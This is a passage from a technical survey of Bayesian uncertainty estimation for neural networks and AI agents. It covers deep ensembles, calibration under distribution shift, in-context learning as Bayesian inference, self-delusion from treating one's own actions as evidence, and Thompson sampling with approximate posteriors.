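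where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. With 100 features, this only requires inverting a 100-by-100 matrix. But the calculation treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the last layer will be equally confident about both.

### Ensembles and random priors

A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. Five networks need five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. Training does not force the networks to disagree where data are missing, so ensembles tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) lists several ways to make the networks more varied, including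 giving each a different random sample of the data and giving each its own random prior.

In an ensemble with fixed random prior functions, member $k$ predicts $f_k(x) = g_k(x) + \beta\, p_k(x)$, where training adjusts $g_k$ but not the random network $p_k$. As in the epinet, training cancels the random part where there are data, so the members disagree mainly in regions without data.

A problem with one unknown shows why this helps. Suppose $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement with noise of variance 1 gives the value 2. The exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. In an ordinary ensemble, every member minimises $(2-\theta)^2 + \theta^2$ and gets exactly 1, so all members agree. If each member instead receives its own draw $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and its own noisy copy $\tilde y$ of the measurement, and minimises $(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + (\theta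 - \tilde\theta)^2$, its answer is $(\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/2$. These answers have mean 1 and variance 1/2 across members, so they are exact samples from the posterior.

This is guaranteed for linear models with Gaussian noise, but not for deep networks. With deep networks, the designer also has to choose $\beta$. If it is too small, the ensemble is overconfident, and if it is too large, the ensemble stays uncertain even where it has enough data to be confident.

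### Tests on changed data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of these methods on data unlike the training data. They trained image classifiers on undistorted images, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. They also tested temperature scaling, a non-Bayesian method that divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant, chosen to make the network's confidence fit the results on held-out images.

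The table gives expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
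| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew, and ensembles held up best. Most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Good calibration on ordinary test images did not predict good calibration on distorted ones, which is why temperature scaling fell behind. The last-layer method was hardly better than a single network.

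Ensembles were not the best method on every task. Variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, but the team found it hard to get working on larger problems. On advertising data with scrambled categories, the ensemble had a slightly higher median calibration error than a single network (0.100 against 0.097), although its predictions were better overall. In a test with bacterial DNA that included unfamiliar species, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it reported at least 90% confidence.

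These results seemed to support Bayesian averaging, but a closer approximation to the posterior does not always give better predictions. Izmailov and colleagues' near-exact posterior beat an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but it was the worst of the methods they compared on distorted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On the most heavily pixelated images, Bayesian averaging was 44% accurate, while a single conventionally trained network of the same design reached 69%.

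Bayesian averaging can make predictions more sensitive than ordinary training does to noise in pixels that never varied in the training data. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A weight attached to such a pixel doesn't affect any training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training pushes the weight to zero, the most probable value under the prior, while Bayesian averaging draws it at random from the prior. If noise brightens the corner at test time, each sampled network multiplies that brightness by a random number. The resulting errors don't cancel in the average, because a typical neuron passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones.

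The same thing happens with any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. A booking agent trained on logs with no infant passengers would have random weights on the infant field. The posterior is correct given its prior, so the problem is the prior, under which an input that never varied in training is likely to matter. Robustness improved with a prior that keeps the first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs don't vary.

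Researchers have questioned whether the exact posterior is worth approximating. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, one artificially sharpened around its peaks. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Without augmentation, the unsharpened posterior did well on ordinary test data, though sharpening still helped on noisy images.

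### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that the predictions of their ensembles were closer to those of the near-exact posterior than variational inference's were, and about as close as those of stochastic-gradient sampling. In their view, ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than some methods designed for it, so they disagree with Ovadia and colleagues, who list ensembles among the non-Bayesian methods.

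The one-unknown example is a good reason for doubt, because an ordinary ensemble reports no uncertainty there. An ensemble also gives its members equal weight, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each solution. Filos and colleagues say only that the members can count as posterior samples "under certain assumptions". *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the literature never discusses how good an approximation must be to count as Bayesian, and proposes testing for characteristic properties instead.

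That approach seems more useful for agents, which need uncertainty that shrinks as evidence arrives and predictions that combine old and new data correctly. Methods called Bayesian can fail to meet these needs. *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth in which common approximations lost information from earlier data when updated in sequence. A closer approximation to the posterior can also perform worse. In the tests on distorted images, ensembles beat the near-exact posterior, partly because each member is a conventionally trained network whose unused weights are near zero.

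Three later results, summarised by Papamarkou and colleagues, make it less clear that the 2019 advice to train about five networks applies to very large models. Abe and colleagues (2022) found that a single larger network provides many of the benefits of an ensemble. Kirsch (2025) found that the disagreement between members collapses as networks grow, apparently because a large network already acts like an ensemble internally. Dern and colleagues (2025) showed theoretically that ensembles of very large networks may give unreliable uncertainty estimates. Ovadia and colleagues had tested whether a larger network could provide the benefits of an ensemble, but doubling the width of their networks did not improve accuracy or calibration on moderately or heavily distorted images. Their networks were tiny by current standards, however.

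### Does a language model have a posterior?

Because a deployed language model is a single network, the entropy formula gives it zero epistemic uncertainty. Training several large models is usually too expensive. Lin and colleagues list alternatives that need less compute, two of which use adapters. An adapter is a small correction to a frozen weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the number in the original matrix. Researchers can train several adapters and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, or compute an approximate posterior over the weights of one adapter.

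Both methods measure uncertainty about what the adapter learned. All the versions share the same frozen model, so a factual error from its original training may appear in every version. Disagreement between adapters is therefore likely to understate the gaps in the model's factual knowledge.

A single model could also have a different kind of posterior, over the task it is doing, which doesn't need several sets of weights. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Xie and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is implicit Bayesian inference. They studied training text in which each document has a hidden "concept", and showed that predicting such text well requires inferring the concept from what came before. As with the two coins in the previous section, this posterior would show up in how the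 model's prediction changes after each new outcome.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this idea with data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. For such data, a Bayesian learner must have the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In words, imagining more data doesn't change the learner's prediction on average. Suppose a learner starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely and sees three heads in four tosses. Its probability of heads is now 2/3. If it imagines another head, this rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average, weighted by its current probabilities of heads and tails (2/3 and 1/3), is still 2/3.

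Researchers repeatedly gave language models 50 outcomes of a biased coin, let them generate more, and compared the results with those of a simple Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 further outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property being tested. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

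A second test checked whether the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank at the Bayesian rate as they saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Failing on the longer sequences is weak evidence against approximate inference, because a model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. Accumulated errors are a less likely explanation for the failures on short sequences. Those failures rule out exact Bayesian inference for these models on very simple problems, but all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Papamarkou and colleagues report mixed results from more recent work. Transformers (the type of network behind language models) can match the exact posterior closely when researchers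 train them on simulated data for that purpose. Pretrained language models come closer to Bayesian behaviour with suitable prompts, special training or averaging over many answers, but they don't reliably show it by default.

The martingale property also offers a way to build a posterior without writing down a prior. One can use a prediction rule with this property to generate a very long run of simulated data, then compute the parameters from that run. Repeating this gives a distribution of parameter values called the martingale posterior. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) uses the principle to justify quick updates after each observation, where repeated sampling would be too slow. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adapts it to inference for large networks.

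### Putting the posterior in the controller

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that a system of agents can reason in a Bayesian way even if its language models don't. They would give the job to a controller, the part of the system that decides which model or tool to call next. The controller keeps probabilities for a few facts that matter to the task, such as whether a booking has the right date, and treats every message as evidence. If source $i$ sends message $z$, the belief in each possibility $y$ changes by the rule

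$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\, p_i(z \mid y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The controller learns $p_i(z \mid y)$ from past cases, and the exponent $\alpha_i$ reduces the influence of unreliable or repetitive sources.

Suppose the controller assigns a 50% probability that the date is correct. A checking model approves 90% of correct dates and 30% of wrong ones, so its approval triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%. If the controller runs the same model again and counts the second approval in full, the probability rises to 90%, even if the second output only repeats the first. With $\alpha = 1/2$ for each approval, the probability stays at 75%.

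Choosing the exponents is difficult. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest basing them on each source's total past loss, but this can't detect when two accurate sources copy each other. The total also grows with every query, so a controller could give a good source too small an exponent just because it queried that source often. Using the average loss would avoid this. For sources that copy each other, Papamarkou and colleagues recommend combining related evidence cautiously and list better methods as an open research question.

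In the proposal by Papamarkou and colleagues, models and tools can remain black boxes that send ordinary messages, although Lin and colleagues describe it as one in which every component reports a posterior and the controller combines them. Lin and colleagues found no agent system in their collection that implements the design, and they treat it as a position rather than an established result. Papamarkou and colleagues concede there is little evidence that agents controlled only by prompts perform worse for lack of explicit probabilities, especially on short, low-stakes tasks. They expect explicit probabilities to help on longer, riskier tasks, where evidence from different sources overlaps and mistakes do more harm.

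## Whether a posterior stays valid when the agent chooses its own data

An agent's data depend on its choices. A booking agent that keeps searching one airline, for example, collects a lopsided record. Its posterior needs no correction for this if three premises hold, each of which can fail: the agent's choices carry no evidence about the world, the truth lies among the models it considers, and it computes the posterior accurately.

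### Why the agent's choices cancel

Write $\theta$ for whatever the agent doesn't know about the world, and $p(\theta)$ for its belief after the opening message. The probability of a history is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\, P(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i, \theta) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i, \theta).$$

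The policy picks each action from the history alone, so $\pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})$ is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels when we normalize the posterior. The agent therefore gets the same posterior as if its actions had been fixed in advance.

The posterior stays valid whether the agent's policy is greedy, random or poor. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) makes this argument for a collector who picks each input by an arbitrary function of everything seen so far. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) draws the same conclusion for stopping rules that don't depend on the unknown parameters. For adaptive trials, *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) states the condition that the next choice must be independent of the parameter, given the history.

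*Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) describes an adaptive experiment as drawing from stacks of results, one for each option, that are fixed before the experiment starts. The experimenter decides which stack to take the next result from, but can't look ahead in any stack or change what it contains.

### Averages and intervals do not have this protection

An agent tosses a fair coin once, and tosses it again only if the first toss lands heads. The last column of the table shows the posterior mean for the coin's probability of heads, under a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

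| Result | Chance with a fair coin | Share of heads | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, then stop | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Head, head | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Head, tail | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin once and tosses it again only if the first toss lands heads. The share of heads then averages 0.375, whereas it would average 0.5 if the agent always tossed twice. But if the agent sees a head and then a tail, the same prior gives the same posterior for the coin's probability of heads under both plans.

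The coin's bias is a special case of a formula from Nie and colleagues. Their collector samples two options once each, then takes a third sample from whichever did better, with ties going to the first option. If the options succeed with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the first option's sample average has a bias of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. The coin corresponds to $\mu_1 = 1/2$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, which gives a bias of $-1/8$.

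The posterior mean isn't unbiased for the fair coin either, since it averages about 0.48. But the posterior is calibrated on average over coins drawn from the prior. If someone applied the rule to a huge number of coins with evenly spread biases, the coins that landed tails on the first flip would have an average probability of heads of 1/3, and the posterior means in the other two rows would also match the averages for their coins. Someone who distrusts the prior has no such guarantee for the particular coin they are flipping.

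Confidence intervals are meant to give such a guarantee for every coin, but the usual ones assume a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin in ten equal batches, computes a 95% interval from all the tosses so far after each batch, and stops as soon as one excludes 1/2. The experimenter will then reject a fair coin about 19% of the time instead of 5%. If the experimenter can keep tossing and checking indefinitely, they are certain to reject it eventually.

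An anytime-valid confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95,$$

so the experimenter may look after every toss and stop at any moment. The price is wider intervals.

Reweighting the data can correct a biased average. Suppose a second toss always follows a head but follows a tail only one time in five. Giving each second toss after a tail a weight of five brings the average of the two tosses back to 0.5, though large weights make the estimate noisy. The method requires a known, non-zero chance of collecting each observation, so it doesn't work for the plan in the table, where a second toss never follows a tail. Nie and colleagues correct the bias in two other ways, with held-out data and with a likelihood that accounts for the selection.

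### When a choice is evidence

The cancellation fails if whoever chose the actions knew something about $\theta$ that the history doesn't contain. A human travel agent may know from years of dealing with a client that they need JFK. A booking to JFK in the logs is then good evidence of what the client needed, and a model trained on those logs is right to treat it as such. But if the model makes the booking itself without the agent's knowledge of the client, the booking is not evidence of what the client needs.

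Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in box $\theta$, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the right box, and a model learns from many recordings that show the expert's choice $a$ and the result $o$, but not $\theta$:

$$P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(a = \theta \mid \theta) = 1, \qquad o = \text{prize exactly when } a = \theta.$$

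The model is a perfect predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that $\theta = 1$ and predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model chooses. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random from $P(a) = 1/2$. Then it applies the same inference as before:

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1.$$

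The model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, but half the time the box contains a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. More recordings of the expert would not help, because the model already fits them perfectly.

The cure is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The model set the action itself without knowing $\theta$, so the action says nothing about $\theta$:

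$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

After the box is open, the correct update is

$$p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

which is the formula that the cancellation argument gave. The deluded model multiplies the right-hand side by an extra factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, which belongs there only when the expert acted.

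With repeated choices, the extra factor can outweigh real evidence. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each other machine 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert starts with a probability of 0.2 for each machine. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to each other machine, by three. But the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by six. The probability that machine 3 is best therefore rises to 0.33, when it should have fallen to 0.08. Every further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds again.

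Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays for each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic leaves little doubt that treating actions as evidence caused the worse results.

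### When no cure is needed, and how to train one in

If the history already contains everything the expert knew, the expert's choice adds no information, so the extra factor leaves the posterior unchanged. This is true for a booking model when the user writes "JFK, because I have a connection there". Rich observations can come close enough, for example when a few frames of video reveal which task a robot faces. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because its formulas use the action as an input that selects a distribution of outcomes and never assign it a probability given $\theta$.

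Otherwise, the model has to learn the difference. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training, then having an expert who knows $\theta$ name the action they would have taken. The loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's answer, but the model's own action goes into the history. This requires an expert to be available during training. Learning the same thing from stored recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed a different action.

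Another approach is to retrain a model on the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code and never had to retry, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The divergence between its predictions and the true chance of success was 1.386. Training on its own games improved its estimate of its chances, cutting the divergence to 0.177, but hardly changed the share of locks it opened, which went from 16.3% to 17.1%.

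Douglas and colleagues describe a related error in which the hidden fact is the player's skill. In their game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond picked two more. A model that imitates the winners will therefore usually start with a heart, as if it were likely to blunder after a diamond, although it could win every time by picking three diamonds.

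Every word a language model writes is an action. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model may continue as if Maxwell's authorship were established, because people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was.

To avoid this, a model must at least distinguish its own words from other people's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that trained assistants can. They gave Llama-3.1-70B answers written by itself and by four other models, and measured the entropy of its next-word predictions. The base model, trained only to predict text, was about equally uncertain on all of them. The version further trained as an assistant was clearly less uncertain on its own text. Among assistants from several model families, the effect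 was absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. This makes a correction possible in principle, but it doesn't show that the models make one. Lower entropy only means that a model is more certain of the next word, which could also happen when it is elaborating on a wrong guess.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Language models make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured whether it did the next addition correctly. They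 judged each addition relative to the previous total, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long conversations better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they still got worse when it did. The exception was a group of Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong.

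*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded in 40.1% of the games without failed actions and in 6.7% of those where failures filled at least 40% of the transcript, mostly because the latter games were harder. To isolate the effect of the text, Wang and colleagues paused games midway and inserted failed actions into the transcript without changing the game. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text of the same length did.

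These results don't prove self-delusion. The prize-or-frog mechanism needs a hidden fact that the expert knew, and the adding task has none, since the dictionary and all the words are in the prompt. A model might instead infer something about the writer. A transcript full of wrong sums will probably continue with more wrong sums, so a network trained to continue text may produce them. This is close to the explanation that Sinha and colleagues favour, and it resembles the card game more than the boxes. Distraction is another possible explanation, and Wang and colleagues leave the internal mechanism open. Both experiments varied how much failure the transcript contained, whereas a direct test of self-delusion would keep the text constant and vary who appears to have written it.

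Two things could also explain the reasoning models' immunity. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, dropping their earlier reasoning from the conversation may help, because they then work out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

One remedy is to remove failures from the transcript. In ALFWorld, deleting a single failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. But a failed search is also evidence, and an agent with no record of which flights were sold out may draw the wrong conclusion from what remains. The cancellation argument also requires the full history that the policy used. An agent could meet both needs by recording outcomes separately and leaving the failed attempts out of the text it reads.

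### A wrong model that steers its own data

The second premise was that the truth lies among the models the agent considers. When it doesn't, a posterior with plenty of data settles on whichever model comes closest to the truth. For an agent, "closest" depends on what it does:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{true}}(o \mid a) \,\big\|\, P(o \mid a, \theta)\big)\Big].$$

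The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model predicts each action's outcome, and the average weights each action by how often the agent takes it. A model can therefore be badly wrong about actions the agent avoids without losing any posterior probability.

Suppose fares on some route average 300 dollars two weeks before departure, 200 dollars at four weeks and 260 dollars at six. An agent may book at any of these times, and it assumes that the average fare follows a straight line. A sloping line is always lowest at one end, so whatever line the agent considers likely, it will book at two weeks or at six, and never at four.

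Its data then come only from the two ends, and a straight line fits two points perfectly. As the data accumulate, the agent becomes increasingly certain that the fare at four weeks is 280 dollars, so it goes on paying 260 when it could pay 200. If it had received equal numbers of fares from all three times, the best line would have missed them by about 27, 53 and 27 dollars, and a routine check would have exposed the mistake.

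The cancellation is still correct here, and the agent has computed its posterior exactly. But its uncertainty estimate is useless, because it assumes that some straight line is right and covers only which one. No measure of disagreement among the lines would lead the agent to search at four weeks. The agent would need another reason to search there, such as a rule that sends a small share of searches to random dates, and would then have to check whether the line fits.

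### Thompson sampling with neural networks

The third premise, a well-computed posterior, matters most when the agent also uses the posterior to choose its actions. The standard way to do this is Thompson sampling, which the *Neural Testbed* used in its bandit problem. The agent draws one model from the posterior and acts on it, so it takes each action with the probability that the action is best. If it gives airline A an 80% chance of being cheaper than airline B, it searches A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the searches of B fall toward zero as the evidence against B grows. Ortega and colleagues showed that their solution to self-delusion amounts to the same procedure. The agent draws $\theta$ from the posterior that ignores its own actions, then acts as the expert would if that $\theta$ were true.

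Thompson sampling never takes an action that can't be the best one, however informative, which is a problem for assistants. An agent that applied it to each step separately and counted only flight bookings as reward would never ask the user a question, because asking doesn't book a flight.

Riquelme and colleagues tested how well approximate posteriors serve this purpose. They turned eight real datasets into contextual bandits, where the learner sees a description of a case, picks one of several actions, and learns the reward for that action only. The neural methods all had two hidden layers of 100 units and, by default, trained in a short burst every 20 steps. Each result is an average over 50 runs with the cases in different orders.

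The table shows the reward each method lost relative to the best possible choices, on a scale where choosing at random loses 100. The mean rank covers all datasets and about fifty entries. Lower is better throughout. All rows use settings the researchers chose in advance.

| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian linear regression | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 |
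| Bayesian last layer | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Network that always takes the highest estimate | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 |
| Black-box α-divergence (a relative of variational inference) | 46.6 | 54.2 | 19.3 | 44.3 | 47.8 |

In the earlier tests on distorted images, dropout and variational inference were both better calibrated than a single network. Here both ranked below a single network with no method for measuring uncertainty. Dropout's rank improved to 20.3 after tuning on one of the datasets, but variational inference never did better than 34.4. The last-layer method had hardly helped with distorted images, but here it was among the best neural methods.

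Linear regression did well even though its linear model is often wrong. Its posterior is exact and updates immediately after each new result. But on Statlog, which needs a nonlinear model, linear regression lost eight times as much reward as the last-layer method, so its exact posterior did not make up for the wrong model there.

Riquelme and colleagues attributed much of the poor performance of variational inference to incomplete training. They tested it on a linear model, where the best approximation that treats the parameters as independent has an exact formula. The difference between that approximation and the true posterior was small compared with the effect of training for more or fewer steps. In supervised learning, one can train until the uncertainty estimates settle, but an agent has to act before they do, and poor estimates then determine what data it gets next.

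This feedback also makes a bad posterior hard to detect. Suppose an agent gets stuck on one poor action. It collects so much data about that action that its approximate posterior for it comes to agree with the exact posterior given the same data. For the other actions, both posteriors stay near the prior. Comparing the two would therefore show close agreement, even though the agent is losing reward at every step.

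The researchers also built a problem in which an agent that explores too little misses large rewards. Each case is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0 each, except in a band near the rim, where one of them gives 50. When the band starts at radius 0.95, it contains only about one case in ten. The last-layer method did best, with losses almost ten times smaller than those of the network that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Ensembles did about as badly as that network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members mostly made similar predictions because they had seen so few of the large rewards.

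### How small an error is small enough

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that keeping the posterior's error below a small fixed limit does not guarantee that the agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero, even with only two actions. They measured the error by α-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

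An agent whose approximate posterior is slightly too wide can keep choosing the worse action forever. Even if the divergence that penalises missing probability is limited to 0.1, the agent may choose the worse action 9.5% of the time, however much data it has, when the exact posterior would have nearly ruled that action out.

An approximation that is too narrow can do more harm. Suppose a misleading prior leads the exact posterior to give the worse action a 95% chance of being better. An approximation that rounds this up to certainty has an error of only 0.05 in the divergence that variational inference minimises, but it makes the agent take the worse action every time. If the results of that action reveal nothing about how the two actions compare, the exact posterior stays at 95%, the approximation's error stays at 0.05, and the agent never learns that the other action is better.

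Forced exploration solves the second problem. If the agent picks an action at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it makes only about ten random choices in 10,000 steps, but it never stops making them. Phan and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about the rewards, a schedule of this kind brings the average loss back to zero even when the error limit is large. In simulations with 50 actions, it also reduced the losses of variational inference and of a five-member ensemble. Forced exploration does not help when the approximation is too wide, because the agent already explores too much.

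These theorems concern approximations constructed to fail, and Phan and colleagues stress that low losses remain possible. For rewards that are linear in known features, *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) bounds the loss of any approximation that keeps two α-divergences within set limits. It uses two because limiting one is not enough. The first penalises excess width, and the second penalises missing probability.

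Progress on deep networks has been experimental. The *Neural Testbed* links the quality of joint predictions to lost reward, so designers can check those predictions before deployment. Ensembles with fixed random priors, which Riquelme and colleagues had not tested, do well on this check. But nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so designers can't verify that an approximation's error stays within the limits the theorems require.

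## Uncertainty about long-run value and the bias from picking the highest estimate

In the bandit problems of the previous section, every action produced its reward immediately and had no effect on the next case. Most agents face longer tasks. A booking agent that buys a cheap outbound flight may find that the only return flight is expensive, so it can't judge the first purchase without estimating the cost of the rest of the trip.

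Reinforcement learning handles this with a value function. Write $s$ for the state, meaning everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy from then on. The Bellman equation links the values at successive steps:

$$Q(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a').$$

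Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The value of an action is its average immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, so an agent that knows the values at the last step can work backwards to the first.

A method must also propagate uncertainty about later steps back to earlier ones. Suppose an agent has bought an outbound ticket many times, always for 100 dollars, but has never looked at return fares from the destination airport. It can predict the price of the outbound ticket exactly, but can predict the cost of the whole trip only poorly. An ensemble that predicts only the immediate cost would show almost no uncertainty.

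### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed that an agent can carry variance back in nearly the same way as value:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \mathbb{E}[P(s' \mid s,a)]\, \pi(a' \mid s')\, u(s',a').$$

The local term $\nu(s,a)$ measures how poorly the data determine this one step. It is the sum of the posterior variance of the average reward and a term for the unknown transition probabilities. In the outbound example, $\nu$ is close to zero for the first purchase, but $u$ is large because the next states have a large $u$.

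By the theorem, $u$ is never smaller than the true posterior variance of $Q$ for a fixed policy, if average rewards lie within known limits and the agent never returns to a state within an episode. In theory, adding the step number to the state satisfies the last condition.

The equation adds variances, whereas many exploration methods add standard deviations. Suppose one option brings a single payment, and the agent's estimate of its average has a standard deviation of 10 dollars. Another brings ten payments, and the estimates of their averages have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 3.16 dollars. Their variances of 10 add up to 100, so the total has a standard deviation of 10 dollars, the same as the single payment. Adding the standard deviations gives 31.6 dollars instead. An agent that explores in proportion to that sum would have to try the second option ten times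 as often as the first before the two looked equally uncertain. In a simulation of this problem, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that such an agent took much longer to identify the better option.

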